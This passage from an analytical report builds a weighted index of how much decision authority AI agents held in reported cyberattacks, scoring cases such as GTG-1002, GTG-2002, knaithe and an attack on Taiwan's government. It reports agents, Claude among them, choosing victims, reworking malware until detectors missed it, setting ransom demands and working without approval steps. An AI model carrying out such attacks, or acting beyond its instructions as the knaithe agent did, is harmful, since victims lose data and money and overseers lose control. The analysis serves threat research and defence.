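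*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also uses five levels, each defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its "operator" is any user who directs all the work, not an attacker. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to rate the risk of companies' own agents. The new measure borrows the focus on what the user does, but it counts only human users, while Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI.

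Feng and colleagues also propose a test that finds the least human help an agent needs to succeed at a task. Like other tests, it measures capability, but measuring delegation requires a rule for interpreting evidence from real events.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents. Kumar and colleagues code the authority that an agent exercised in the event, regardless of what its maker advertises. In one case, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. They label the agent semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval, but within a task that the user had set. They treat details that a source omits as missing information, so if a report doesn't mention an approval step, they don't conclude that there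 was none.

### The ten decisions and their weights

The list roughly follows the course of an intrusion. Each decision has a weight from 1 to 3, which reflects how serious its consequences usually are and how hard they are to reverse.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective | What the attack is for | 3 | It shapes every later choice |
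| 2. Target | Which organisation to attack | 3 | It determines who suffers |
| 3. Moving from looking to attacking | Whether to break in | 3 | It turns research into an intrusion |
| 4. Technique | How to get in or move on | 1 | The attacker can usually try another |
| 5. Next step after failure | Whether to retry, change course or give up | 1 | The attacker can usually reconsider |
| 6. Use of stolen access | Which accounts and systems to enter with it | 2 | It widens the intrusion and may alert defenders |
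| 7. Which data matter | What is worth having | 1 | The attacker can revise the choice before taking anything |
| 8. Taking data or doing damage | Whether to copy, destroy or publish | 3 | The victim can't undo it |
| 9. Terms put to the victim | How much to demand, and by when | 2 | A demand is easier to lower than to raise |
| 10. When to stop or hand over | Whether to leave, stay or pass the access on | 2 | It can prolong the harm or bring in other attackers |

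Each kind of decision has the same weight in every case. The choice of technique, for example, gets a weight of 1 even in the rare attack where it turns out to be disastrous. Fixing the weights loses some accuracy, but it prevents an analyst from adjusting them after seeing the result.

### The scale and the formula

Each decision gets a score from 0 to 4. The scores correspond roughly to the ten levels of automation published in 1978, in the condensed form that researchers usually cite.

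| Score | Who decides | Sheridan and Verplank's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human decides | 1: the computer offers no help |
| 1 | The agent proposes and the human chooses | 2 to 4: it lists every option, narrows them to a few or suggests one |
| 2 | The agent decides and a human approves first | 5: it acts if the human approves |
| 3 | The agent acts, and a human is told and can stop it | 6: it gives the human a limited time to veto |
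| 4 | The agent acts and no human is told beforehand | 7 to 10: it acts, and tells the human afterwards always, on request, when it chooses or never |

In military terms, a score of 2 is approval before action and a score of 3 is command by negation. The top four levels share a score because whether the agent tells the operator afterwards doesn't change who made the decision.

Coders need some rules for awkward cases:

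- If the operator's stored instructions settle a question, the score is 0. If they only narrow it, coders score what remained open and note the instruction in the profile.
- An approval from another agent doesn't count. If no human was told, the score is 4.
- A score of 3 requires a person who could have read the warning and objected in time. Otherwise the score is 4.
- If a decision arose many times, coders score the most consequential occasion. Kumar and colleagues instead record the highest level of independent action in the event, which would hide an operator's control over the few occasions that mattered most.

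To calculate the index, multiply each score d by its weight w, add up the products, and divide by the largest total they could have reached:

index = Σ(w × d) ÷ (4 × Σw)

Suppose all ten decisions arise in the invented attack on the freight company, so the weights add up to 21. When the operator names the company and settles the ransom, the only decisions the agent makes alone are the technique, the response to failures and the use of stolen access. The index is then 16 ÷ 84, or 19 per cent. When the operator asks for any company worth robbing, the human decides only the objective, and the index is 72 ÷ 84, or 86 per cent. Between the two versions, the index rises by 67 percentage points, while the action share rises by a fifth of a percentage point.

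The analyst leaves a decision that never arose out of both sums. If a decision arose but nobody can attribute it, the analyst keeps it in and calculates the index twice, scoring the decision 0 the first time and 4 the second. The gap between the two results equals the unknown decisions' share of the total weight. In JADEPUFFER, the ransomware operation whose instructions no investigator has seen, the objective and the target would both be unknown. If all ten decisions arose there, those two alone would leave a gap of 29 points.

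Kumar and colleagues handle disputed labels in a similar way. Among the 380 events in which the agent itself acted, 33 per cent involved real harm according to their labels. Reassigning every contested label to lower that figure as far as possible gave 27 per cent, and reassigning them to raise it gave 42 per cent. This range shows how much the disputed cases could change the result. Collecting more cases with the same gaps would not narrow it, as a larger sample would narrow a poll's margin of error.

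### GTG-1002 scored decision by decision

For the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic gives enough detail to score the first eight decisions.

| Decision | d | w | w × d | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0 | 3 | 0 | Nothing suggests that the agent chose it |
| Target | 0 | 3 | 0 | A person entered each target |
| Moving from looking to attacking | 2 | 3 | 6 | The agent waited for a human to approve the break-in |
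| Technique | 4 | 1 | 4 | The agent found the weaknesses and worked out how to proceed |
| Next step after failure | 4 | 1 | 4 | The agent changed its approach without waiting for an operator |
| Use of stolen access | 2 | 2 | 4 | Humans authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Which data matter | 4 | 1 | 4 | The agent sorted records by intelligence value |
| Taking data or doing damage | 2 | 3 | 6 | A human approved the final selection |
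| Total | | 17 | 28 | 28 ÷ 68 = 41 per cent |

The spies made no demand, so the decision about what terms to put to the victim isn't scored. The group probably passed its access to other teams, so someone decided when to stop or hand over, but Anthropic doesn't say who. Counting that decision as unknown gives a range of 37 to 47 per cent.

The index of 41 per cent is about half of Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent because the index measures authority, while Anthropic's figure measures labour. Claude made some decisions alone and shared others with the operators, so the index doesn't mean that Claude made 41 per cent of the decisions.

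Four of the scores are open to dispute, and the score for taking data is the hardest to settle. The human approval in Anthropic's general description supports a 2, but in its detailed example the review came after the download, which points to a 4. Guru and colleagues later stated that a human directed the final removal of data, which could justify a 0. These accounts may differ because the operators worked differently with different victims, or because "downloaded" refers to a step before the data left the network.

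The other three disputes matter less. The operators who approved each break-in had read the agent's findings, so they may have approved its technique too. The operators may have authorised only the most sensitive access and left the rest to the agent. A human who approves a selection of records helps decide which data matter.

| Change to one score | Index |
|---|---|
| No change | 41% |
| Technique falls from 4 to 2 | 38% |
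| Use of stolen access rises from 2 to 4 | 47% |
| Which data matter falls from 4 to 2 | 38% |
| Taking data falls from 2 to 0 | 32% |
| Taking data rises from 2 to 4 | 50% |

A one-point change in a decision's score moves the index by 4.4 percentage points if the decision has weight 3 and by 1.5 if it has weight 1. If every dispute were resolved in the same direction, the index would be 26 per cent at the lowest and 56 per cent at the highest. The unknown tenth decision widens that range to 24–61 per cent. "About 40 per cent" is therefore a reasonable summary, but "41 per cent" implies more precision than the evidence supports.

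The GTG-1002 operators may also have given all three approvals without much thought. Feng and colleagues warn that users who only approve an agent's actions may lose interest and rubber-stamp them, and these operators spent as little as two minutes on a review. If they never seriously considered refusing, the agent had real authority over those decisions too, and scoring them 4 would raise the index to 65 per cent. The table keeps them at 2 because Anthropic documents the approvals but not how carefully the operators considered them.

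### The knaithe session

In the knaithe session, by contrast, the agent appears to have had far more authority, though it achieved far less. The operator probably set the objective and left the agent to choose the targets, when to attack, the technique and how to respond to failure. If so, the scores for the first five decisions are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the index is 32 ÷ 44, or 73 per cent. No intrusion succeeded, so the later decisions never arose.

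This result depends heavily on the score for the target. If the operator's instructions actually determined which organisations to attack, that score would fall to 0 and the index to 45 per cent.

The 73 per cent figure and GTG-1002's 41 per cent are not quite comparable because they cover different decisions. On the first five decisions alone, GTG-1002 scores 14 ÷ 44, or 32 per cent, so the difference in delegation is larger than the gap between 73 and 41 per cent.

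The attack with the higher index did less damage, as far as anyone knows, so analysts also need a measure of harm to judge how dangerous an attack was.

Published cases alone also cannot show whether delegation makes attacks more harmful. In the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the events where a generative AI agent acted as an assistant or needed approval, 24 per cent where it was semi-autonomous and 54 per cent where it was fully autonomous. But most of the assistant cases are flaws that researchers found and reported before anyone was harmed, whereas more than half of the fully autonomous ones are attacks or accidents in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how each event came to light, the figures were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no clear trend.

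### Why the profile belongs with the index

Very different attacks can have the same index. For example, a gang's agent might pick the victim, decide to attack and choose the technique, all without telling anyone. Once the agent is inside, people might take over and make the remaining decisions. If this attack involves the same eight decisions as GTG-1002, it also scores 28 ÷ 68, or 41 per cent.

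| Decision | GTG-1002 | The invented gang |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 0 | 4 |
| Moving from looking to attacking | 2 | 4 |
| Technique | 4 | 4 |
| Next step after failure | 4 | 0 |
| Use of stolen access | 2 | 0 |
| Which data matter | 4 | 0 |
| Taking data or doing damage | 2 | 0 |
| Index | 41% | 41% |

An investigator might be able to prove that a person selected the victim in the GTG-1002 case, but not in the gang's case, where the agent made the selection. The operators also face different limits. The gang can find new victims as fast as its agent can search, but it needs people for every intrusion. The GTG-1002 operators had to name each victim, but could then leave much of the intrusion to the agent.

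This is essentially the Defense Science Board's complaint about levels, and it applies to an index too. Publishing the profile answers most of it, because readers can see which decisions produced the number, dispute a particular score and recalculate the index with their own weights. If an operator changed what it delegated during a campaign, for instance by dropping an approval step after the first few victims, analysts should publish a separate profile for each period.

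### Whether two coders would agree

A score is useful only if another person reading the same evidence would give roughly the same one. Testing this requires two people to score the same attacks without seeing each other's answers. Kumar and colleagues had a second reviewer check all 487 of their records, but the reviewer could see the existing labels, so they rightly published no agreement figure. No second person has independently scored GTG-1002 or the knaithe session either.

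The simplest figure is the percentage of scores on which the coders agree, but some of that agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. If p is the share of scores on which the coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose two coders score eight decisions in each of ten attacks and agree on 60 of the 80 scores, or 75 per cent. If they would have agreed on 30 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A weighted version suits this scale better because it treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 0 and 4.

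Kappa can mislead when nearly every attack gets the same score, which will probably happen with the objective. In an invented set of 20 attacks, two coders each score the objective 0 in 19 attacks and 4 in one, but they pick different attacks for the 4. They agree on 18 attacks, or 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers should therefore publish the raw percentage agreement next to kappa for each decision.

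Researchers should test agreement on each decision's score as well as on the index, because disagreements can cancel out in the index. If one coder scores choosing the target 4 and taking data 0, and another does the reverse, their indexes match even though they disagree completely about who chose the target.

Coders will probably agree most about approvals that an attacker wrote into the scaffolding and least about proposals, where they have to judge whether the agent offered real alternatives (a 1) or had effectively decided and was asking for consent (a 2). Often there won't be enough evidence to give a score. Kumar and colleagues found that their public sources didn't cover authority or reversibility well enough to analyse, and that for 390 of the 487 events the sources didn't show how any controls had performed.

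### Objections to the weights and scores

The weights are a matter of judgement, and others could reasonably be chosen. Equal weights would be a strange choice, because they would treat the target as no more important than the technique. In GTG-1002, equal weights raise the index from 41 to 56 per cent, because humans kept the most heavily weighted decisions. Across all combinations of weights from 1 to 3, the index for that campaign ranges from 38 to 75 per cent. The chosen weights put it near the bottom of that range, so if they are wrong, the index is probably too low.

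Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. On each of the first five decisions, the knaithe session scores at least as high as GTG-1002, so no set of positive weights could reverse their order. When one profile scores higher on some decisions and lower on others, the order may depend on the weights, and analysts should say so.

The choice of decisions also affects the index. "Technique" and "next step after failure" are closely related, and merging them into one decision of weight 1 would lower the index for GTG-1002 from 41 to 38 per cent. An attack has no natural number of decisions, so the best remedy is to fix the list and use it for every case. The present list suits intrusions, but a separate one would be better for influence campaigns, which may not involve a break-in.

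The weights reflect how much harm a kind of decision can do, which leads to the related complaint that weighting by consequence brings harm back into a measure of delegation. But the weights do not depend on how much damage a particular attack did, so the knaithe session can score 73 per cent without a single successful intrusion.

Averaging the scores treats every step on the scale as the same size, so moving from 0 to 1 counts as much as moving from 3 to 4, although nobody has shown that it should. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed may be about as risky as one that needs none, which suggests that 2 should be closer to 4. Two extreme assumptions show how much the spacing can affect the result. GTG-1002's index falls to 18 per cent if only a 4 counts as delegation, and rises to 65 per cent if a 2 counts as much as a 4. The knaithe session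 stays at 73 per cent under both assumptions because its scores are all 0 or 4.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are in the right order. If an agent only offers options but filters them first, and the human has no other way to learn what it left out, it may have more influence over the outcome than its score of 1 suggests, even though it seems to have less authority than an agent that selects an action. A coder can note that the operator saw only what the agent presented, as when Claude sorted the stolen records in the GTG-1002 campaign, but the scale has no score for this.

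## Which decisions attackers hand over first

If attackers delegate for the same reasons armies do, they should let AI agents choose the technique and the next step early on, and share the choice of data with them. They should keep decisions about the victim, the ransom and any irreversible damage for themselves. Most cases published in 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction. The main exception is the choice of victim, which some attackers keep, others delegate, and at least one has done both.

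### Two cases from 2025

The earliest case is an influence campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025). A business promoted its clients' political messages in several countries through more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with a political leaning that the operator had assigned. Claude decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post.

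The clients had the political aims, the operator turned them into personas, and Claude applied the personas to individual posts. Each of Claude's choices was trivial, easy to undo and dependent on a post it had just read. There were also too many choices for one person to make. If each of 100 accounts had come across 50 posts a day, one person spending ten seconds on each post would have needed almost 14 hours a day. No post went viral, and the operator relied on steady contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, so a few bad choices would hardly have mattered.

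A data thief delegated much more that summer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid. Claude scanned thousands of systems for weaknesses, worked out how to get in and chose which data to take. Stored instructions gave it preferred methods and rules for ranking targets, but Anthropic calls them only a guide.

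Claude also read the victims' financial records and calculated how much to demand. Most of the demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. For each victim, it drew up a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or threatening people named in it.

Anthropic concludes that Claude made strategic decisions about how to make money from the thefts. However, a plan that lists options leaves someone to choose between them, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the criminal changed a sum or rejected a recommendation. The decision scores 1 on the scale from 0 to 4 if the criminal made a real choice, but Claude had real authority over the ransom if the criminal accepted whatever it proposed.

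A ransom involves more than one decision, so the prediction that attackers would make the ransom decision themselves was too simple. The criminal's aims and contacts determine how to profit from a theft, but how much a victim can pay depends on the victim's accounts, which Claude had just read and the criminal probably hadn't. A criminal working alone may also have less of a reputation to protect than a ransomware gang, so one badly judged demand does less harm to the next negotiation.

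### Technique and the next step

In nearly every well-described case from 2026, the operator left at least some of the technical choices to an agent. The Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 did so on a large scale. Its agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If any could, the agents decided what to change, rebuilt the malware and tested it again until they no longer detected it. People in effect set the goal and left the method to the agents, stepping in mainly to revise the stored instructions.

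GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had agents search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. The agents proposed a possible flaw, wrote code to test it on a laboratory copy of the product and revised the code after each failure. A mistake in the laboratory wasted only computing time, so the operators had little reason to supervise each attempt.

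Attackers who let an agent decide its next step don't always let it choose the technique. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an apparently profit-seeking attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of the year. The attacker then set up agents that collected thousands of login details in under six hours. The attacker gave the agents written playbooks on how to scan and what to collect, and CyberInsider reports that the agents resolved errors themselves as they arose. The attacker had thus chosen much of the technique in advance but left the agents to decide how to respond to failures, which is a reason to score these two kinds of decision separately.

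When Google published that case on 8 September, it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. In November, it reported that attackers had done so.

An intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance is harder to classify. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026) reconstruct it in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* from files the attacker left open to the internet in July. The agent ran on Hermes, an open-source framework, and worked inside the ministry's network without approval steps. It listed machines and looked for ways to reach more powerful accounts.

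However, the operator had supplied the program that the agent used for this search, and the five surviving logs mainly record the program's output. They contain little evidence of whether the agent chose between different approaches. "Unattended" is accurate, but the agent may have exercised no more judgement than the program required.

### The knaithe case

The most detailed record of an agent choosing its own targets comes from a campaign in which the agent did not break into any systems. Unit 42 traced the campaign to a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. The operator sent tasks through Telegram to an agent that combined Hermes with a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 recovered the operator's opening task and a sequence of the agent's actions from a session on 7 May 2026, but no later instruction.

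The agent first tried to exploit a flaw in a product for building AI applications. It found 84 installations on the internet, one of which looked vulnerable. When its attempts failed, it assessed the product as too little used to justify more effort and looked for another product.

The AI agent counted the installations of ten families of products and searched for recently published attack code. It then compared the candidates by how serious their flaws were, how many systems ran them and how likely an attack was to succeed. It chose a workflow automation tool with 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

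The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attempts on those three also failed, because the systems required a login. It was scanning more than 50 others when the recovered record ended.

This is better evidence of delegated judgement than a corrected command, because the agent replaced one set of possible victims with another. The operator may still have restricted the agent to China, since all of the operator's autonomous campaigns targeted Chinese systems. If so, the agent chose the victims within a country the operator had picked.

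Unit 42 estimates that the agent did in minutes targeting analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours manually. That estimate seems too high, because someone with the same search tools who spent five minutes on each of the 40 systems would have finished in under three and a half hours.

The same operator also attacked systems by hand and had more success, obtaining data from three organisations and control of 11 servers. Unit 42's count of more than 460 targets covers both the manual and autonomous work, so it doesn't measure how many the agent attacked.

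One of the manual targets was a government body in Malaysia. The operator worked on it over several days, refined the attack and took more care to hide its origin. Unit 42 regards this as a sign of greater intent than in the indiscriminate campaigns against Chinese systems.

The two campaigns are useful to compare because the operator's skill and tools were roughly the same in both. The operator let an agent choose among thousands of similar servers in one, but personally attacked a particular government body in the other. This suggests that attackers choose the victim themselves when they care who it is.

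But the operator also worked by hand against victims who seem to have been interchangeable, such as the owners of the 11 servers, which weakens the comparison. The operator may have chosen manual methods because they worked better. The Malaysian attack also involved no agent, so it can't show which decisions an operator delegates after personally choosing an important victim.

### Who chooses the victim

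In the Thai case, the attacker's scripts named the ministry's machines and internal addresses, so a person had almost certainly chosen the ministry before the agent began the work recorded in the logs. The operator then let the agent explore without approvals, but directed it to a folder that held personnel records. Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that those files left the network.

GTG-20006 divided the work similarly. It pursued more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government or military drones, and a human made each targeting decision. A person also entered every target in the GTG-1002 campaign. A spy who wants the plans for a particular drone has to target an organisation that holds them.

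Criminals who can sell almost anything they steal have less reason to be selective about their victims. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it. One affiliate's programs downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys, so the victims were whichever organisations had left these in their apps' code.

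Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. Those companies became victims because of the supplier they used, and there is no sign that the agents compared them with other possible victims.

An operator can therefore stop choosing individual victims in at least two ways. Knaithe's agent judged which systems were worth attacking. The search for leaked passwords applied a filter, much as the Slammer worm attacked any computer that answered, so its operator delegated little judgement.

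Anthropic says that humans are still heavily involved in selecting targets, making money from what they find and reviewing results. This is compatible with the knaithe case if choosing a victim involves two decisions, first about the category and then about the target within it. People seem to have chosen the category in most of these cases, or at least no published evidence shows an agent doing so. They leave the second decision to an agent or a filter when any target in the category will do.

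Letting an agent choose the victim can cost an attacker more when victims differ in value. Suppose ten possible victims are each worth $10,000 to an attacker. An agent that picks one at random does as well as an operator who studies them all. If one victim is instead worth $100,000 and the other nine are worth nothing, a random choice still yields $10,000 on average, but the right choice yields $100,000. Handing over the choice then costs the operator $90,000 on average, unless the agent can recognise the valuable victim.

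A criminal's AI agent can often recognise a valuable victim from published revenue figures. A spy's agent may not be able to, because a victim's value depends on what a government wants to know, and the government may not have disclosed that to outsiders.

Operators don't always let an AI agent choose the targets, even when the victims are interchangeable. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in the same report, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. Any company that could provide access would have done, but in one of the workflows the operator kept a separate file for each target, which suggests that a person still approved the list.

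This explanation fits GTG-10007 least well. Its operators gave agents a set of sectors to examine, and the results of each round expanded the list for the next. The agents surveyed foreign governments, while the operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China. One would normally expect an espionage group to care more about the foreign governments.

Surveying a network commits an attacker to much less than breaking in, so the operators may have seen the foreign list as leads. But the group also took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If its hands-on work really was limited to China, agents may have carried out at least part of this theft from an important foreign target without close direction.

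### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of agents had attacked Taiwan's government over four days in July. The agents started from one government website, mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026).

Accounts of the attack differ over how autonomous it was. SecureWorld called it fully autonomous in the headline *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), and Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* attributes a similar view to experts. Dream called it "near-autonomous", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Many of the security professionals in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted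 cyberattack on government systems* also stopped short of calling it fully autonomous.

The evidence that agents chose the techniques is fairly strong. Dream describes sessions in which the agents searched public databases and security research for methods suited to the systems they had found. They also corrected their own mistakes. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid of manual work and agent-assisted attacks, but that description doesn't identify which parts people did.

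Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that "somebody had to choose who to attack". A person very likely did make the decision to attack Taiwan's government, although this is an inference and not something Thomas found in the evidence.

It is less clear who chose the later targets. The operation spread to government suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Tenable says the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. It also says the order of targets matches the known priorities of Chinese intelligence, which could mean that a person supplied a list. But an agent told to gather intelligence on Taiwan might well pick a nuclear agency without a list.

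Dream recovered nearly 1,400 files from the operation and may be able to tell whether the attackers or the AI agent chose the later targets. It declined to share the data with Reuters, so outside analysts depend on its interpretation. Until others can examine the instructions, the answer should be treated as unknown.

### The cases side by side

The table below covers the intrusions but not the influence campaign, which needs a different list of decisions. "Shared" means the agent proposed and a person chose, a person gave approval, or the operator's instructions settled part of the question. A question mark means the decision arose, or probably did, but the published evidence doesn't show who made it. A dash means the decision isn't known to have arisen.

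| Case | Target | Whether to break in | Technique | Next step after failure | Which data matter | Taking data | Terms put to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Shared | ? | Agent | Shared | Agent | ? | Shared |
| Knaithe, with the agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | – | – | – |
| Knaithe, by hand in Malaysia | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | – |
| Thai Finance Ministry | Human | ? | Shared | ? | Human | – | – |
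| Taiwan's government | Human at first, then ? | ? | Agent | Agent | ? | ? | – |
| Google's credential-theft case | ? | ? | Shared | Agent | Human | ? | – |
| GTG-20006 | Human | ? | Shared | Agent | ? | ? | – |
| GTG-10007 | Shared | ? | Agent | Agent | ? | ? | – |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Shared | ? | Agent | Agent | Agent | ? | Human |

Agents chose the technique, or shared in choosing it, in all eight rows that involve an agent. They did the same for the next step in seven of those rows. An agent had full control over the choice of target in only one row. No row shows an operator keeping control of technique while the agent chose the target, which would have been strong evidence against the military comparison.

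In every case where an agent had some control over the choice of target, it had full control over the technique. The simplest explanation is that attackers delegate technique first and sometimes delegate the target later. The cases don't show this order directly, because each one covers a different attacker at a single point in time. A longer record of one group would be better evidence.

The choice of data falls between technique and target in the order attackers hand over decisions, as predicted, but the evidence is thin. The Thai operator directed the agent to a folder, and the attacker in Google's case specified login details in advance. But Claude chose the data for GTG-2002, and the ShinyHunters affiliates often left their agents to find whatever was valuable.

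The question marks are concentrated in the highest-weighted decisions. Who decided to break in is known only for the two knaithe rows. Seven rows involved a decision about taking data, but who made it is known only for the Malaysian attack, which involved no agent. For example, GTG-20006's scheduled jobs copied files from victims' cloud storage with nobody present, but Anthropic doesn't say how much the operators had decided in advance.

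The prediction that attackers will keep irreversible acts for themselves remains largely untested. In the JADEPUFFER ransomware operation, an agent encrypted data beyond recovery. This might be a counterexample, but nobody has published the agent's instructions, so it is unclear whether a human told it to do so.

### Rival explanations

Attackers don't seem to delegate decisions simply according to what agents do reliably. If they did, choosing a victim should have been among the first decisions they handed over, because comparing lists of companies or servers is easier than breaking into them. Knaithe's agent, for example, chose its targets sensibly but failed at every break-in. Yet GTG-20006 trusted agents with difficult engineering and kept the much simpler task of naming the victim.

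Agents' reliability better explains when attackers delegate. Only 6.5 per cent of the accounts in Anthropic's year-long study used AI to spread inside a network, although military practice suggests that attackers would hand over choices about how to do this early. They probably waited until agents could do it well enough. Operators can sensibly hand over only the decisions an agent is competent to make, and they still keep some of those.

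Operators' skill may also explain which decisions they hand over, since Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to keep the decisions they know most about. The ShinyHunters affiliates fit this prediction well. Anthropic says the operator often doesn't understand the victim's systems and leaves the specifics to the AI.

But skilled operators hand over technical choices too. One member of GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another, yet the group left much of its research to agents. Skill can't explain why knaithe delegated in one campaign and not in the other, because the same person ran both. Skill may help explain GTG-2002's ransoms, since estimating what a company can pay takes financial knowledge that a hacker may lack.

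The numbers don't support a third possibility, that operators delegate the choice of victim once they have too many to choose individually. GTG-2002 shared the choice with Claude for 17 organisations, while people chose more than 20 for GTG-20006 and roughly 30 for GTG-1002. Close supervision needn't be slow either, since the attacker in the Mexican breach compromised six government bodies in nine days, according to Trend Micro.

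The most serious rival to interchangeability is the explanation that attackers first hand over decisions where a mistake would harm them least. Both explanations predict almost the same thing about victims. A failed attempt on one of 25,209 servers does the attacker almost no harm, while a failed attempt on a ministry may alert the only victim that matters to the attacker. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which many victims would do but choosing the wrong one would harm the attacker.

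After the Colonial Pipeline attack, DarkSide took back control of choosing victims from its partners, although they could extort money from almost any large company. The consequences of a mistake therefore affect whether attackers delegate a decision, even when victims are otherwise interchangeable.

Concern about mistakes is less useful for explaining who chooses the technique. The Thai operator let an agent work without approvals inside a ministry, where a clumsy command could have exposed the whole intrusion. An operator who mainly wanted to avoid mistakes would have supervised the agent more closely there than anywhere else.

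Operators can also misjudge how much harm a mistake will do. After knaithe sent a command over Telegram, the agent began sharing files from the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. That made the operator's access keys, target lists and session logs public, and gave Unit 42 its evidence. Stopping the file server could not undo the disclosure, even though choosing a folder looks like a minor, reversible decision that anyone would delegate.

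The best account combines two of these explanations. Reliability limits what operators can delegate. Within that limit, they hand over a decision when they expect a poor choice to do them little harm, either because another victim will do just as well or because they can try again. The ransom is the least certain part of this account, because GTG-2002 is the only case with much detail about it.

### How the cases came to light

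Investigators select unusual attacks to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A case where the operator gives an agent unusual freedom is more likely to fit that description than one where the operator asks it to fix a script.

The knaithe, Thai and Taiwanese cases share a different bias, because all three became known through files that investigators found online. In the knaithe case, the agent itself exposed the files. If unattended agents make such mistakes more often than closely supervised ones, investigators will find a disproportionate number of operators who delegate a lot.

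The effect could be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 attackers, 200 let an agent choose the victims. If 10 per cent of those 200 expose their files, compared with 2 per cent of the other 800, investigators will find 20 attackers who delegate the choice and 16 who don't. Agents will appear to choose the victims for 56 per cent of attackers, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

Exposed files are fairly common. Hunt.io and Diachenko searched for the distinctive folder where Hermes stored its results and got 575 hits. The search grouped its results by server and file name, so the number of servers must be smaller. If each server had five such files, as the Thai attacker's did, there would be 115 servers. Hermes is also popular with people who aren't attackers, so some of the folders may belong to them.

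Published cases probably omit failed attacks too. No victim would have reported knaithe's agent, because it never broke in, and only its mistake with the folder revealed how it had chosen its targets. Many other agents may have chosen targets and failed without anyone noticing, so published cases could understate how often attackers try to delegate the choice of targets, although the exposed files bias the estimate upward.

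For these reasons, the table can't reliably show how many attackers delegate a given decision. This bias has less effect on the order of delegation within each attack. Investigators may well find a disproportionate number of operators who give their agents freedom, but that wouldn't explain why the agents that helped choose victims also controlled the technique.

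## What logs can show about who decided

Most of the question marks in the published cases stand for missing records. An investigator can look for the missing information in the AI provider's logs, files the attacker left behind, and the victim's system logs. Nobody designed these sources to show who made a decision, and some show it much better than others.

### Three kinds of record

A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can see the operator's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the time of each. An investigator can use these to attribute most choices within a session by checking who first raised an option and who made the final choice. How much a provider can reconstruct depends on the product. In its research on agents that customers build themselves, Anthropic studies each tool call separately and can't reconstruct how the calls fit together. For Claude Code, its own product, it can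 link the calls into whole sessions.

The attacker's files can be even better evidence, because they may include notes, target lists and stored instructions as well as sessions. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions from a server an attacker hijacked, including the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, so the agent almost certainly chose the techniques.

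Recovered files can also be misleading. The attacker in the OALABS case had copied a software developer's installation of Claude, so the logs included the developer's earlier sessions designing websites. Counting every human message would have combined two people's activity. An agent on an attacker's computer may also have had nothing to do with the attack. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, studied files from a group of attackers, one of whom mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines. He used AI throughout his own servers, but no recovered conversation connects it to the mining tools.

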